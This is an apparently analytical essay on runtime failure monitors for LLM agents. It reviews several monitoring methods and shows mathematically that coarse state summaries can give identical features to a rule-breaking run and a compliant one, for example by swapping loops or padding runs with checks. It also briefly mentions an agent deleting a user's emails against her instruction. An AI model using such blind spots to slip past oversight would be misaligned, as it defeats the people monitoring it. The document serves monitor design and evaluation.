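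The typical error of an estimated proportion p after n observations is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true probability of some move is 1/4, the error is about 0.007 with 4,000 observations and about 0.31 with two, which makes the second estimate practically worthless. This is the standard tradeoff between detail and reliability. Cho and colleagues prove a version of it for their machine, in which the error of the transition probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state.

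The same problem occurs within a single run. If an agent edits ten times and a quarter of edits fail on average, the run's measured failure rate is typically off by 0.14. Splitting the editing state into two, each with five visits, increases this error to 0.19 for each half. The split helps only if the two halves' failure rates differ enough to outweigh the extra noise.

Cho and colleagues compared their machine with Alergia, a 1994 algorithm, to test whether more detailed states would be better. Alergia starts from the same prefix tree but merges two nodes only if the activities that follow them occur with statistically similar frequencies. In principle, it could keep a check after a backup separate from a check without one if the agent behaves differently afterwards. It produced between 1 and 6 times as many states as their machine.

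With the same types of features and the same classifier, the last-activity machine had a higher cross-validated AUROC than Alergia on eight of nine datasets and tied on the ninth, AgentNet. The largest lead was 0.789 against 0.606, on an older retail dataset. On held-out runs, the last-activity machine was ahead in seven comparisons, tied in one, and slightly behind on SWE-smith.

Cho and colleagues attribute this result to too few observations per state. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit the results well. On WebArena, Alergia had 149 states against 25 and trailed by only 0.020. On the airline data of tau2-bench, it had 23 against 18 and trailed by 0.128. On AgentNet, it had 45 against 25 and didn't trail at all. If thin data were the main problem, WebArena should have shown one of the largest gaps. Alergia's extra states usually failed to improve the average ranking,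 but other kinds of extra states might still help, because Alergia chooses its states by what the agent does next and not by whether a later action is acceptable. A longer context didn't help the surprise features either. Their AUROC fell by 0.021 on average when they took one more activity into account.

States can also be too coarse. When Cho and colleagues kept only the role of each message, such as user or tool, the three tau2-bench datasets had at most three labels each. The finer default labels raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.20 on these datasets and on the smartphone tasks. This makes sense because, for a customer-service agent, looking up an order is quite different from canceling it.

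*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), an older study of learned policies, also found that an intermediate level of coarseness worked best. It monitored agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. Such an agent assigns each available action a Q-value, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. The monitor divides each Q-value by a chosen width d and rounds up. Two situations share an abstract state if the results match for every action. With d = 0.2, Q-values of 0.31 and 0.39 both become 2, while 0.41 becomes 3. A larger d gives fewer, coarser states.

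Zolfagharian and colleagues chose d separately for each of three simulated tasks, and report that the chosen widths gave the highest F1 and the earliest predictions. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of failures caught:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The best widths reduced 424,962 concrete states to 1,659 for balancing a pole on a cart, 247,035 to 13,171 for driving a car up a hill, and 115,730 to 136 for driving on a highway. These reductions are large, but they all leave far more than one state. The best number of states varied by a factor of almost a hundred between tasks, so no single level of coarseness is right for every task.

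The monitor records only whether a run has visited each abstract state, not the order of the visits. It still caught all 99 violations in the pole task, all 132 in the hill task and 40 of 59 on the highway. Counting the visits to each state improved the highway F1 score later in the run, from about 85% to 92%, but also produced more false alarms.

Ignoring order does little harm in tasks like these. The cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation determine what happens next under a fixed policy, regardless of how the cart got there. The monitor's success is therefore good evidence that coarse states can predict failures that depend on the present situation, but it's hardly any evidence about failures that depend on a forgotten instruction.

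### States written by hand

A designer who knows which facts matter can build them into the states. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes each situation by a list of predicates, statements that are either true or false. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Three predicates allow at most eight states, fewer than most of the machines above have.

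The third predicate carries a little information about the past. If the robot's last action was to carry in the groceries, the last-activity merge keeps only that action, but the predicates still record that the stove is on and whether the robot has been away too long. For the tidying agent, the predicate "a backup exists" would also carry information about the past. It would have the correct value at the moment of deletion whether the backup was made one step earlier or forty.

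The monitor learns a Markov chain over these states by counting moves in recorded runs. In one case, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, a probability of about 17%. The program also adds one to the count of every move that the designer considers possible, so that a move missing from a small sample doesn't get a probability of zero.

During a run, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will ever reach an unsafe state. Suppose that each minute an absent robot returns with probability 0.3, stays away safely with probability 0.6 and exceeds the time limit with probability 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that the danger ends for good when it returns. The probability p of a violation then satisfies

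p = 0.1 + 0.6p

so p = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the probability of remaining safe is 0.75. The monitor intervenes when this falls below a threshold θ. It would act here if θ were 0.9 but not if it were 0.7.

Wang and Wei tested the method on simulated driving and household tasks, with only 30 recorded runs per scenario or task. In driving, the monitor warned of every violation before it happened. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but the warning time ranged from 15.84 seconds in one scenario to a uselessly short 0.01 seconds in another. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7. At that setting, the monitor also raised false alarms on every safe drive, so the long warning has little value.

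For the household tasks, the language model GPT-4o-mini controlled the agent. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.38% of tasks. Stopping the agent whenever the probability of remaining safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe runs to 2.60%, but also reduced completion to 10.42%. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt instead reduced unsafe runs to 14.07% and completion to 47.74%, which is probably the better compromise for most uses.

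Cho and colleagues implemented this method and ran it on five of their datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.641, compared with 0.817 for their own method. The gap was smallest on SWE-agent, at 0.116, and was 0.232 on the telecom data. They tried 20 settings of this method on each dataset and reported the best result, which favored it.

However, they ran the method without the predicates that give it its strength. No such predicates existed for their datasets, so they used the activity itself as the state. That is a fair test of using the method without domain knowledge, but Wang and Wei designed it to use predicates, and it might have done much better with a few well-chosen ones.

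The comparison doesn't test the last-activity merge either. That merge also produces one state per activity, so the two methods had nearly the same states and nearly the same number of visits to each. Cho and colleagues suggest that the rival method had too few visits to each state, but the gap more likely arose because one method compressed each run into a single estimated risk, while the other gave a trained classifier dozens of features, including message lengths and errors.

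Hand-written predicates cover only what their designer thinks to include. Wang and Wei warn that an abstraction that is too coarse may omit delayed effects or behaviour that depends on history, and that this can bias the estimated risks. They also derive a bound on how many runs the monitor needs for its probabilities to be accurate, but the bound does not cover this problem. If the designer forgets the predicate about backups, more data will only give a more precise estimate of the average risk across runs with and without backups.

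### Runs that loop and runs that seem finished

Cho and colleagues used k-means clustering, which groups runs with similar features, to look for different types of failure in SWE-agent. They set the number of groups to two, and the groups were well separated, with a silhouette score of 0.885 (the maximum is 1).

In 44% of the failures, the agent got stuck. These runs average 99 steps, and half of them end while the agent is still editing. The other 56% average only 29 steps, and 98.7% of them reach the state for submitting a solution. In these runs, the agent searched, edited and submitted a wrong solution.

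Coarse states reveal stuck runs because a run that keeps returning to the same few states has unusual visit frequencies, and often a high error rate in the editing state. Failed runs that submit are harder to detect. Reaching the submit state is the strongest sign of success in a simpler version of the classifier, so more than half of all failures look like successes on this feature.

Their length doesn't give them away either. Failed SWE-agent runs are on average 29 steps longer than successful ones. The two groups together imply an average of about 60 steps for failed runs, which leaves about 31 for successful runs, almost the same as the 29 for failures that submit. (These lengths don't fit the average of 87 steps that the paper gives for SWE-agent as a whole. They do fit its held-out runs, which average 56.)

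The classifier must nevertheless detect some of these failures. Cho and colleagues don't give separate scores for the two groups, but their overall AUROC of 0.799 sets a lower limit. Even if the classifier ranked every stuck run above every successful one, the average AUROC a for the runs that submit would have to satisfy

0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × a = 0.799

which gives a ≈ 0.64. If the stuck runs scored only 0.9, a would be about 0.72. The result is approximate, because the groups come from the whole dataset and the AUROC from the held-out fifth. It suggests that the classifier does better than chance on failures that end in a submission, but perhaps not by much.

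None of this shows that such failures have distant causes. The agent may have misread the problem at step 2 or made its only mistake in the last edit. Looping also doesn't always indicate failure. On WebArena, successful runs loop more than failed ones, perhaps because hard websites require more exploration.

Cho and colleagues also built a simpler monitor that works during the run, using one rule based on how much the run loops and another based on how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, it raised the alarm after 32% of the run on average, with a precision of 85.9%, a recall of 95.5% and an F1 of 0.904.

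But 84.3% of SWE-agent runs fail, so a monitor that flags every run has a precision of 84.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.914. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the two-rule monitor has a slightly lower F1.

Of 1,000 runs, about 843 would fail and 157 would succeed. At 95.5% recall, the monitor catches about 805 of the failures. At 85.9% precision, it flags about 937 runs in total, so about 132 of its alarms are false. It would therefore stop about 84% of the runs that were going to succeed.

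Cho and colleagues respond to the base-rate problem by citing AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of failures. Their features reach an AUROC of 0.66 a quarter of the way through the run, near the average time of the alarm. This is a reasonable response, and it shows some real signal early on. But the 0.66 comes from a trained classifier with many features, not from the two rules, and it means that a failing run outranks a successful one only about two times in three.

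Stricter settings are more useful. With a much higher threshold on looping alone, precision rises to 95.6% and recall falls to 38.9%. In the same 1,000 runs, the monitor would catch about 328 failures and wrongly stop about 15 successful runs. Someone who wanted to save computing time could well accept this. But the monitor would miss most failures, presumably including nearly all of those that end in a tidy submission.

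The results on other datasets are mixed. On the airline data, the two-rule monitor had an F1 of 0.776, a little above the roughly 0.75 from flagging every run. On the retail data, the runs it flagged were slightly less likely to fail than average. On SWE-smith, it caught every failure, but its precision was no better than the base rate, so it was in effect flagging every run.

### How many failures an AUROC can hide

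Failures are invisible to a monitor when the features it computes for them have the same distribution as those of passing runs. The monitor can't tell these failures from passing runs better than chance, however good its classifier is. A high AUROC limits how many failures can be invisible, but the limit is surprisingly loose.

In the earlier example, ranking 10% of failures at chance lowered an otherwise perfect AUROC to 0.95. More generally, if a share s of failures is invisible and the monitor ranks all the others above every passing run, then

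AUROC = (1 − s) × 1 + s × 1/2 = 1 − s/2

and therefore s = 2 × (1 − AUROC). For the telecom data, with the best score of 0.941, s is 0.118. About 12% of failures could be invisible. For SWE-agent, with 0.799, the figure is about 40%. It is 21% for ATBench and 59% for SWE-smith, though the SWE-smith score comes from only about 100 held-out runs and could easily be off by several points.

These are upper limits, not estimates. The calculation assumes that the monitor is perfect on every visible failure, which is unlikely. If it ranks visible failures correctly with an average probability r instead, the share becomes

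s = (r − AUROC)/(r − 1/2)

For SWE-agent, r = 0.9 gives s = 0.101/0.4, or about 25%. If r is 0.799, s is zero, and the monitor is mediocre at detecting failures of every kind. The AUROC alone can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would have to publish separate scores for different kinds of failure, or at least the full distribution of risk scores.

A better classifier or more training runs may improve a monitor that is mediocre on all failures. But if a monitor is excellent on 60% of failures and can't detect the other 40%, neither will help with that 40%, because the features don't contain the necessary information. The designer would have to change the states or add features.

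Detectors built on coarse states may also catch some failures with distant causes. An agent that forgets its backup may be careless in other ways too, and its errors or unusually short messages could raise the risk score even though the detector has no record of the backup. Some of the success of coarse states may come from such indirect signs. None of the nine datasets labels how far back the cause of each failure lies, so we can't tell from these scores whether the detectors miss long-range failures.

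## When a failing run and a passing run look the same

No classifier can recover information that its inputs lack. For monitors, the argument has three parts:

1. A monitor's verdict depends only on the features it computes from a run.
2. Some failing run and some passing run have exactly the same features.
3. The monitor therefore gives both runs the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

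Let f(τ) be the features of a run τ, and let g be the classifier that turns features into a verdict. If f(τ₁) = f(τ₂), then g(f(τ₁)) = g(f(τ₂)), whether g is a single threshold or a large neural network. Randomizing the verdict doesn't help either. If the monitor flags runs with these features with probability q, it misses the failing run with probability 1 − q and wrongly flags the passing run with probability q. On average it makes (1 − q) + q = 1 error on the pair, whatever q is.

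The first premise is true by definition if "features" means everything the classifier receives, but it's easy to overlook what the classifier doesn't receive. Cho and colleagues also predicted failure with three kinds of neural network, two of which (the GRU and the Transformer) can process a sequence in order. The networks received either the per-state features or a summary of the run, made up of its activity counts, its length and its entropy, which measures how evenly the run spreads over the activities. The per-state features did better in 20 of 21 comparisons, which is a good reason to use them. But neither set of inputs included the ordered list of steps, so the networks couldn't learn from it.

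Better grouping of the activities doesn't solve the problem. On ATBench, Cho and colleagues used the recorded outcomes to group 14 activities into six larger states and then three phases, which raised the AUROC from 0.553 for plain activity counts to 0.696. But they also prove that knowing an activity's group leaves the outcome at least as uncertain as knowing the activity itself, so a good grouping can make information easier to use but can't add any.

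That leaves the second premise, which needs an example.

### Two runs with the same features

The tidying agent's acceptable run is check, backup, check, delete, check, and its unacceptable run is check, delete, check, backup, check. To compute the surprise of each run, we use the earlier probabilities. Every run starts with a check. After a check, the agent checks again with probability 1/2, makes a backup with probability 1/4 and deletes with probability 1/4. After a backup, it deletes immediately with probability 1/2. We also assume that it checks after the other half of backups and after every deletion.

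| Feature | Backup first | Deletion first |
|---|---|---|
| Activity counts | 3 checks, 1 backup, 1 deletion | 3 checks, 1 backup, 1 deletion |
| Adjacent pairs, once each | check–backup, backup–check, check–delete, delete–check | check–delete, delete–check, check–backup, backup–check |
| First and last activity | check, check | check, check |
| First-order likelihood | 1 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/32 | 1 × 1/4 × 1 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/32 |
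| Average surprise | 1 bit per step | 1 bit per step |
| Highest surprise | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Steps above 1.5 bits | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

We also assume for now that messages of the same type have the same length, that every step takes the same time, and that no command fails. The remaining per-state features are then also the same in both runs.

One surprise feature, the drift in average surprise from the first half of a run to the second, might still separate the runs. The steps of the acceptable run have surprises of 0, 2, 1, 2 and 0 bits, and the steps of the unacceptable run have surprises of 0, 2, 0, 2 and 1 bits. If the middle step counts towards the second half, every half averages 1 bit and neither run drifts. If it counts towards the first half, the acceptable run still has no drift, but the unacceptable run's average rises from 2/3 of a bit to 3/2 bits.

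Adding five checks to the end of each run removes this difference. The first half is now the original five steps and the second half is five checks with 1 bit each, so the drift is zero in both runs. Any other feature that depends only on the activity counts or adjacent pairs within each half is also the same in both runs. These features include the entropy of each half and the change in how often a state follows itself, which Cho and colleagues found were among the strongest predictors on their coding datasets.

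Dividing the runs more finely still doesn't distinguish the failing run from the passing one if enough checks are added to the end of both. Cho and colleagues also compare early, middle and late phases, and test a monitor that uses only the last ten moves. With ten extra checks, each run has fifteen steps. The original five steps fill the first third, and the last ten moves all go from one check to another. If each run is divided into k equal parts, 5(k − 1) extra checks are enough to keep the original steps within the first part.

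A feature that recorded the average position of deletions would still separate the runs, because the deletion is step 4 in one and step 2 in the other. Cho and colleagues list "temporal" features for each state without fully defining them, so their monitor may use something similar. But a slightly longer pair defeats this feature too:

- check, backup, check, delete, check, delete, check, backup, check
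- check, delete, check, backup, check, backup, check, delete, check

Both runs contain the same adjacent pairs, twice each, and the average position of backups and of deletions is step 5 in both, but only the second run breaks the rule. A monitor could separate the runs by recording when the first backup and the first deletion happened, but it would then be storing the fact that the rule depends on, which needs only a single bit. The argument therefore applies to particular sets of features, and a small set can be good enough if it includes that fact.

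Cho and colleagues overstate their claim that different orderings map to distinct states. Their one supporting result is that the length of a SWE-agent run predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.659, while structural features reach 0.790 and do no better when length is added. This is decent evidence that the features measure more than length, but it doesn't show that they preserve order.

### Swapping loops

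The pair is easy to construct because both runs keep returning to the same state. After the first check, the acceptable run makes two loops, "backup, check" and then "delete, check". The unacceptable run makes the same loops in the opposite order. Swapping two loops that start and end in the same state never changes the activity counts, the adjacent pairs, the final state or the first-order likelihood. A run with five different loops from one state has 5! = 120 possible orders, and a monitor that uses only these features cannot distinguish between them.

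Most swaps are harmless. If an agent searches two folders in the opposite order, the outcome is usually the same. The order matters when one loop depends on something another loop establishes.

The machine rejects nearly all shuffled runs because a random shuffle usually creates adjacent pairs that never occur in real runs. Swapping loops creates no such pairs, so the machine doesn't detect it. Cho and colleagues concede that adversarial traces can pass replay if they preserve the statistics of adjacent pairs, but an agent can also produce such a trace by accident if it forgets to make a backup and makes one later.

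Swaps are often possible in real traces of coding agents. In the SWE-agent data, 49.9% of all visits are to the user-message state, apparently because the harness returns the result of each command as a user message. The machine therefore returns to this state after almost every action, and the state does not show whether the agent has just searched, edited or run a test.

This probably explains why the frequencies of adjacent pairs predict failure hardly better than the frequencies of single activities. On SWE-agent, a classifier that used pairs had an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.694 for single activities. On SWE-smith, where tool results take up 47.2% of visits, both scored 0.708. If nearly every action has a result on either side, counting pairs is almost the same as counting actions.

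How much accuracy a monitor loses depends on how often the failing order occurs. Suppose the tidying agent follows the probabilities above, so its next step never depends on whether a backup exists. It then produces the two five-step runs equally often. Half of the runs with these features fail, and a monitor that uses only these features can't predict which ones better than chance.

Other counts are more informative. If a run has b backups and d deletions, each with a check on either side, all orders of these loops are equally likely. The first is a deletion in a share

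d/(b + d)

of them. With one backup and three deletions, the run breaks the rule with probability 3/4. A coarse monitor can learn this risk and rank such runs above others, but it can't find out which of them broke the rule.

More training data would only make the estimate of 3/4 more precise. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies how to trace the final outcome of a long process back to one of its stages. In that task, many samples can separate two hypotheses even if their outcomes have almost the same distribution. But a monitor has to judge each run separately, from a single set of features.

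### States that keep what matters

A sufficient state is a summary of the past that loses nothing relevant to the verdict on any continuation. An idea that John Myhill and Anil Nerode developed in 1957 makes this exact. Take two histories u and v, and let V be the verdict on a whole run. The histories are equivalent if

V(uw) = V(vw)

for every continuation w, where uw means u followed by w. For the tidying agent, "check" and "check, backup, check" are not equivalent, because a deletion as the next step makes the first run fail and not the second. Any number of further checks would leave both runs acceptable, so those continuations don't reveal the difference.

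Every history of the tidying agent belongs to one of three classes:

- **Nothing yet:** the agent has made no backup and no deletion.
- **Protected:** the agent made a backup before any deletion.
- **Failed:** the agent made a deletion before any backup.

A summary is sufficient if it never puts histories from different classes into the same state. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest deterministic machine that always gives the right verdict has exactly one state per class. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite machine always gives the right verdict.

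Three states are therefore enough here, one fewer than the last-activity merge uses. The merge fails because it groups histories by the wrong property, which puts histories from all three classes in its *check* state: "check", "check, backup, check" and "check, delete, check".

Good predictions don't guarantee a sufficient state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. Their predictor ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If each column holds 1,000 disks, its height can take 1,001 values, and a move there is illegal only when the column is full. The share of boards with no full column is (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%, and on all of them every move the predictor predicts is legal, so its predictions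 look nearly perfect.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in trained models. They trained transformers on the turn-by-turn directions of taxi rides in Manhattan, and nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were valid. But when they reconstructed the map implied by the models' outputs, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours. These models generated routes rather than monitoring for failures, but the result is a reason not to judge a monitor's states by how well they predict the next step.

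John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell's concept of lumpability makes the difference clearer. It applies to a Markov chain whose detailed states someone has sorted into blocks. Let p(x, y) be the probability of moving from x to y. The chain is lumpable if, for any two states x and x′ in the same block and for every block B,

Σ p(x, y) = Σ p(x′, y), summing over all y in B.

Lumpability means that the current block predicts the next block as well as the detailed state does. It concerns what the agent will do next, whereas sufficiency concerns whether what the agent does is acceptable. A summary can have either property without the other.

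For the tidying agent that ignores its backups, the last activity is a summary that is lumpable but not sufficient. The detailed state records the last activity and whether the agent has made a backup. After a check, the probability of a deletion is 1/4 with or without a backup, and the other probabilities don't depend on the backup either. Grouping states by last activity therefore doesn't make predictions worse, and extra memory wouldn't reduce the cross-entropy. But the grouping discards whether the agent has made a backup, which decides the verdict.

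The three classes above are sufficient but not lumpable. "Nothing yet" covers both the start of the run and every history that consists only of checks. At the start, the next step is always a check, so the probability of moving to "protected" is 0. After a check, it is 1/4. A monitor with these three states always gives the right verdict, but it predicts its own next state less well than it could if it separated these two cases.

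Alergia separates histories only if the agent behaves differently after them. It could therefore reveal that the backup matters when the agent is careful, but not with this careless agent, which breaks the rule more often. A designer who adds memory only when it improves prediction may leave it out where it is most needed for monitoring.

### Forgotten order and missing content

In the swapped runs, the labels are accurate, but the merge loses their order. Labelling can also lose information, such as which files were deleted. Suppose the user asks the tidying agent to delete some old drafts. One run deletes the drafts, and another deletes the user's tax records. Both runs are labelled check, backup, check, delete, check, and both satisfy the backup rule. Even a monitor that stored the full sequence of labels could not tell them apart.

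These two losses need different fixes. Adding the folder name to each label would separate the drafts from the tax records, but it wouldn't separate the swapped runs, which delete the same files. To tell those runs apart, the monitor would have to keep a record of whether a backup came first, which wouldn't help with the drafts and tax records. Some failures need both fixes. When Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails, a monitor that recorded only "user message" would have lost the content of her instruction, and one that kept only the latest activity would have lost the fact that she had given it.

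Data from Cho and colleagues show that content matters in practice, because a correct and an incorrect repair can consist of the same sequence of searches and edits. SWE-agent's failed runs follow 1,496 distinct sequences of activities and its successful runs follow 275, and 41 sequences appear in both groups. On SWE-smith, each of the 123 failed runs follows its own sequence, and successful runs follow 330. Eleven sequences appear in both groups, so 11 of the failed runs (9%) match a successful run label for label.

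A monitor that receives only the labels must make at least one error for every sequence shared by a failing and a passing run, even if it keeps the complete order. This gives a minimum of 41 errors on the 2,000 SWE-agent runs and 11 on the 500 SWE-smith runs, about 2% in both cases. The minimum is low mainly because so few sequences repeat. A monitor could reach it by storing the outcome of every sequence in the data, but that would be useless for a new run. The error rate on new runs could be much higher.

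Cho and colleagues report only five distinct sequences among 1,824 telecom runs, almost certainly using coarser labels than the 42 activities behind their other telecom results. If there were only five possible sequences, log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits would be enough to identify a whole run, but a neural network trained on the 42 activities needed 0.835 bits per step, or about 53 bits for an average run of 63 steps. Missing content would be a far bigger problem if the 42 activities did produce only five sequences.

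Dropping content is the reason for using an abstraction, and it's often harmless. In Emadi's example, two sentences say in different words that x equals 5, and a judge of the reasoning can safely treat them as the same. But two factory parts with the same quality grade may come from different lots of material, and if a later stage is sensitive to the material, the grade leaves out something important. Likewise, an agent's labels can safely leave out a detail if no later verdict depends on it.

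### Do distant causes leave local symptoms?

The example assumes that the two runs differ only in their order. In real failures, an agent that missed something early on may later retry commands, produce errors or write long messages. A monitor could then detect the problem without storing any record of its cause.

There is good evidence for such symptoms. On SWE-agent, 48.6% of edits in failed runs produce an error, compared with 36.8% in successful ones. Long edit messages are among the strongest signs of failure on both coding datasets. On the airline data, failed runs average 4.2 turns of conversation and successful ones 2.8. Cho and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.825 on SWE-agent using only the last ten moves of each run, so much of the evidence of failure there was visible near the end, whatever the cause. The same method scored only 0.590 on SWE-smith.

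A symptom is useful only if it is more common in failing runs. Suppose a monitor checks for one symptom, which occurs in a share p₁ of failing runs and p₀ of passing runs. Its AUROC is

1/2 + (p₁ − p₀)/2.

If retries occur in 60% of failing runs and 20% of passing ones, flagging every run with a retry gives a balanced accuracy of 0.7. If they occur in 30% of both, it gives 0.5, which is no better than chance, however serious the retries look. Failed edits in SWE-agent's runs are a real signal of failure, but more than a third of the edits in successful runs fail too.

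Whether a symptom appears depends largely on whether the environment enforces the rule the agent broke. The agent that built a website in the wrong directory eventually got an error message because Git can't work outside a repository. The tidying agent's deletion succeeds with or without a backup because the deletion tool doesn't require one. Similarly, an email program will delete a message even if the user asked the agent to wait. Local symptoms are therefore plausible when an early mistake makes a later command fail, but much less likely when the agent violates an instruction, permission or precaution that only the user cares about.

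The tidying agent's two runs might still differ slightly. A backup made after the deletion copies fewer files, so the message from checking the copy should be shorter. Suppose the folder holds 1,000 files, the agent deletes 20, and each check lists every file it finds. In the acceptable run, the three checks list 1,000, 1,000 and 980 files, an average of about 993. In the unacceptable run, they list 1,000, 980 and 980, an average of about 987. The difference is less than 1%, and folders vary in size far more than that. If the agent deletes 900 files, the averages are 700 and 400, which is easier to notice. But a run on a smaller folder could also average 400, so the monitor would have to compare the later listings with the first one, which requires memory.

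An error that appears after the deletion may help to classify the finished run, but it comes too late to save the files. Some failures show little sign of trouble even at the end. For example, the 56% of SWE-agent failures that are short nearly always reach the submit state.

Symptoms may also vary between agents. When Cho and colleagues tested detectors on a different language model, the average AUROC fell most on the airline data, from 0.926 to 0.773, and least on the telecom data, from 0.956 to 0.905. This is possibly because models react differently to the same problem. For example, one may apologise at length while another retries without comment. The rule about backups is the same for every model, so a monitor that tracks the backup itself wouldn't depend on these reactions.

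## How distance weakens the evidence, and how to test for missing memory

Even when an early mistake leaves a symptom, the symptom may fade. Suppose an agent can work in the right folder or the wrong one, and at each step it moves to the other folder with probability 0.1. A run fails if the agent started in the wrong folder, but the monitor's only input is the agent's current folder. After one step, the current folder matches the first one 90% of the time, so it is strong evidence of whether the run will fail. After 20 steps, it matches only about 51% of the time, so it provides almost no evidence.

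### How fast the evidence fades

Score the right folder as +1 and the wrong one as −1. If the present score is x, the expected score one step later is 0.9x − 0.1x = 0.8x. Every further step multiplies it by 0.8 again, so if both folders are equally likely at the start, the correlation between folders n steps apart is

r = 0.8ⁿ.

Mutual information measures how much one fact reveals about another. One bit is enough to answer a fair yes-or-no question. For this chain, the present folder and the first one share

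1 − h((1 − r)/2) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When r is small, this is about 0.72r². A monitor that flags every run currently in the wrong folder has an AUROC of 1/2 + r/2, by the formula that applies to any single symptom.

| Steps since the start | Correlation | Shared information (bits) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.079 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.008 | 0.55 |
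| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0001 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.50 |

The information never quite reaches zero, so someone with enough runs could still show that the first folder and the present one are related. Detecting a correlation of r takes on the order of 1/r² runs, which is about 90 runs at a distance of 10 steps, 7,500 at 20 and 57 million at 40. But this doesn't help a monitor that has to judge one run. At 20 steps, guessing the first folder from the present one is barely better than a coin toss, even if the monitor's designer knows the correlation precisely.

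The tidying agent's backup is different because it doesn't come and go at random. If it exists at step 2, it still exists at step 42, and the verdict on the deletion depends on it as strongly as at step 3. But the evidence of the backup in the monitor's summary can fade. With the last-activity merge and an agent that ignores its backups, that evidence is gone as soon as the agent makes another check.

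### The signal decay bound

The data-processing inequality is the general rule behind this. If a monitor computes features F from a trace T and a score S from the features, then for any early event E

I(E; S) ≤ I(E; F) ≤ I(E; T),

where I is mutual information. Processing can't add information about the early event. It doesn't have to lose any either, so the inequality alone doesn't imply that evidence fades with distance.

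Emadi uses a stronger version, which limits how much of a difference can survive each step. The difference between two probability distributions P and Q is measured here by

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x).

Let P be the case where the agent certainly started in the wrong folder, and Q the case where both folders were equally likely. The difference between P and Q is 1 at the start, 0.64 after one step and 0.41 after two. The contraction coefficient η is the largest share of any such difference that can remain after one step. For a two-state chain that flips with probability p, η is (1 − 2p)², which gives 0.64 for the folders. It would be 1 if the agent never changed folder and 0 if it chose a folder at random each time.

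Now suppose two hypotheses about step t differ by Δ² at that step, and the run ends at step H. Emadi proves that the difference in the final outcome is at most η^(H−t)Δ², and that anyone who sees only outcomes needs at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)²/(η^(H−t)Δ²)

independent runs to tell the hypotheses apart. Here ε is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss. For the folders, with ε = 0.1 and Δ² = 1, this gives at least 6,100 runs at a distance of 20 steps and about 530,000 at 30.

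Turning the formula round gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance at which n runs could be enough:

H − t ≤ ln(nΔ²/(1 − ε)²)/ln(1/η).

The horizon for the folders is 21 steps with 10,000 runs and only 31 with a million. The contraction coefficient, η, affects the horizon far more than the amount of data does. In one of Emadi's examples, the horizon with a million outcomes is about 110 steps when η is 0.9 and only 32 when it is 0.7.

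Repeating the same task many times helps even less, because repeated runs tend to share their mistakes. If the outcomes of runs from the same starting point have a correlation of 0.2, 500 runs give only about as much information as five independent ones. Emadi also uses the bound to explain why networks trained only on final outcomes often give nearly the same value to every early step. Under the bound's assumptions, the outcomes contain too little information for the networks to do better.

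An intermediate check shortens the distance. If every step loses the same share of the difference, evenly spaced checks are best for the worst-placed step. In a run of 100 steps with a horizon of 21, this means four intermediate checks, one every 20 steps. Where steps lose information faster, the checks should be closer together.

These results assume that the runs are independent and that the coarse states are lumpable, meaning that they form a Markov chain of their own. Every step must remove at least a fixed share of the difference between the two hypotheses, and the outcome must depend only on the final coarse state. The hypotheses can differ at only one step and must have the same probabilities afterwards.

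The backup rule doesn't fit these assumptions. Emadi points out that a designer can always make the states lumpable by adding more context. If the designer adds whether the agent is protected or has already failed, η is 1 because neither status ever changes, and the evidence doesn't fade. If the designer leaves the status out, the verdict no longer depends only on the final coarse state, so the theorem doesn't apply. The bound is therefore good evidence about mistakes whose effects weaken over time, such as a confused plan that the agent may or may not correct, but it doesn't show that distant causes are undetectable in general.

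Emadi extends the result to states that are only approximately lumpable. If each step departs from the ideal by at most δ, the bound on the difference between the outcome distributions grows by 2(H − t)δ. For 50 steps and δ = 0.001, this increase is 0.1, which seems tolerable. With δ = 0.01 it is 1, the largest possible value, so the bound no longer limits the difference. An agent whose behaviour depends even slightly on something its coarse states omit could easily have a δ above 0.01.

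### Nested tasks can carry information further

The folder chain passes information along one step at a time, but agents' tasks are often nested. A goal splits into subtasks, which split into smaller ones, and a decision at the top can affect steps that are far apart.

Suppose a task splits in two, each half splits in two again, and after ten levels there are 1,024 steps. Each part is either careful or careless, with a 90% chance of matching the part above it. The first and last steps are 1,023 steps apart, but the path between them has only 20 links, ten up and ten down. Their correlation is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, the same as for folders 20 steps apart. In the simple chain, the correlation over 1,023 steps would be around 10⁻⁹⁹.

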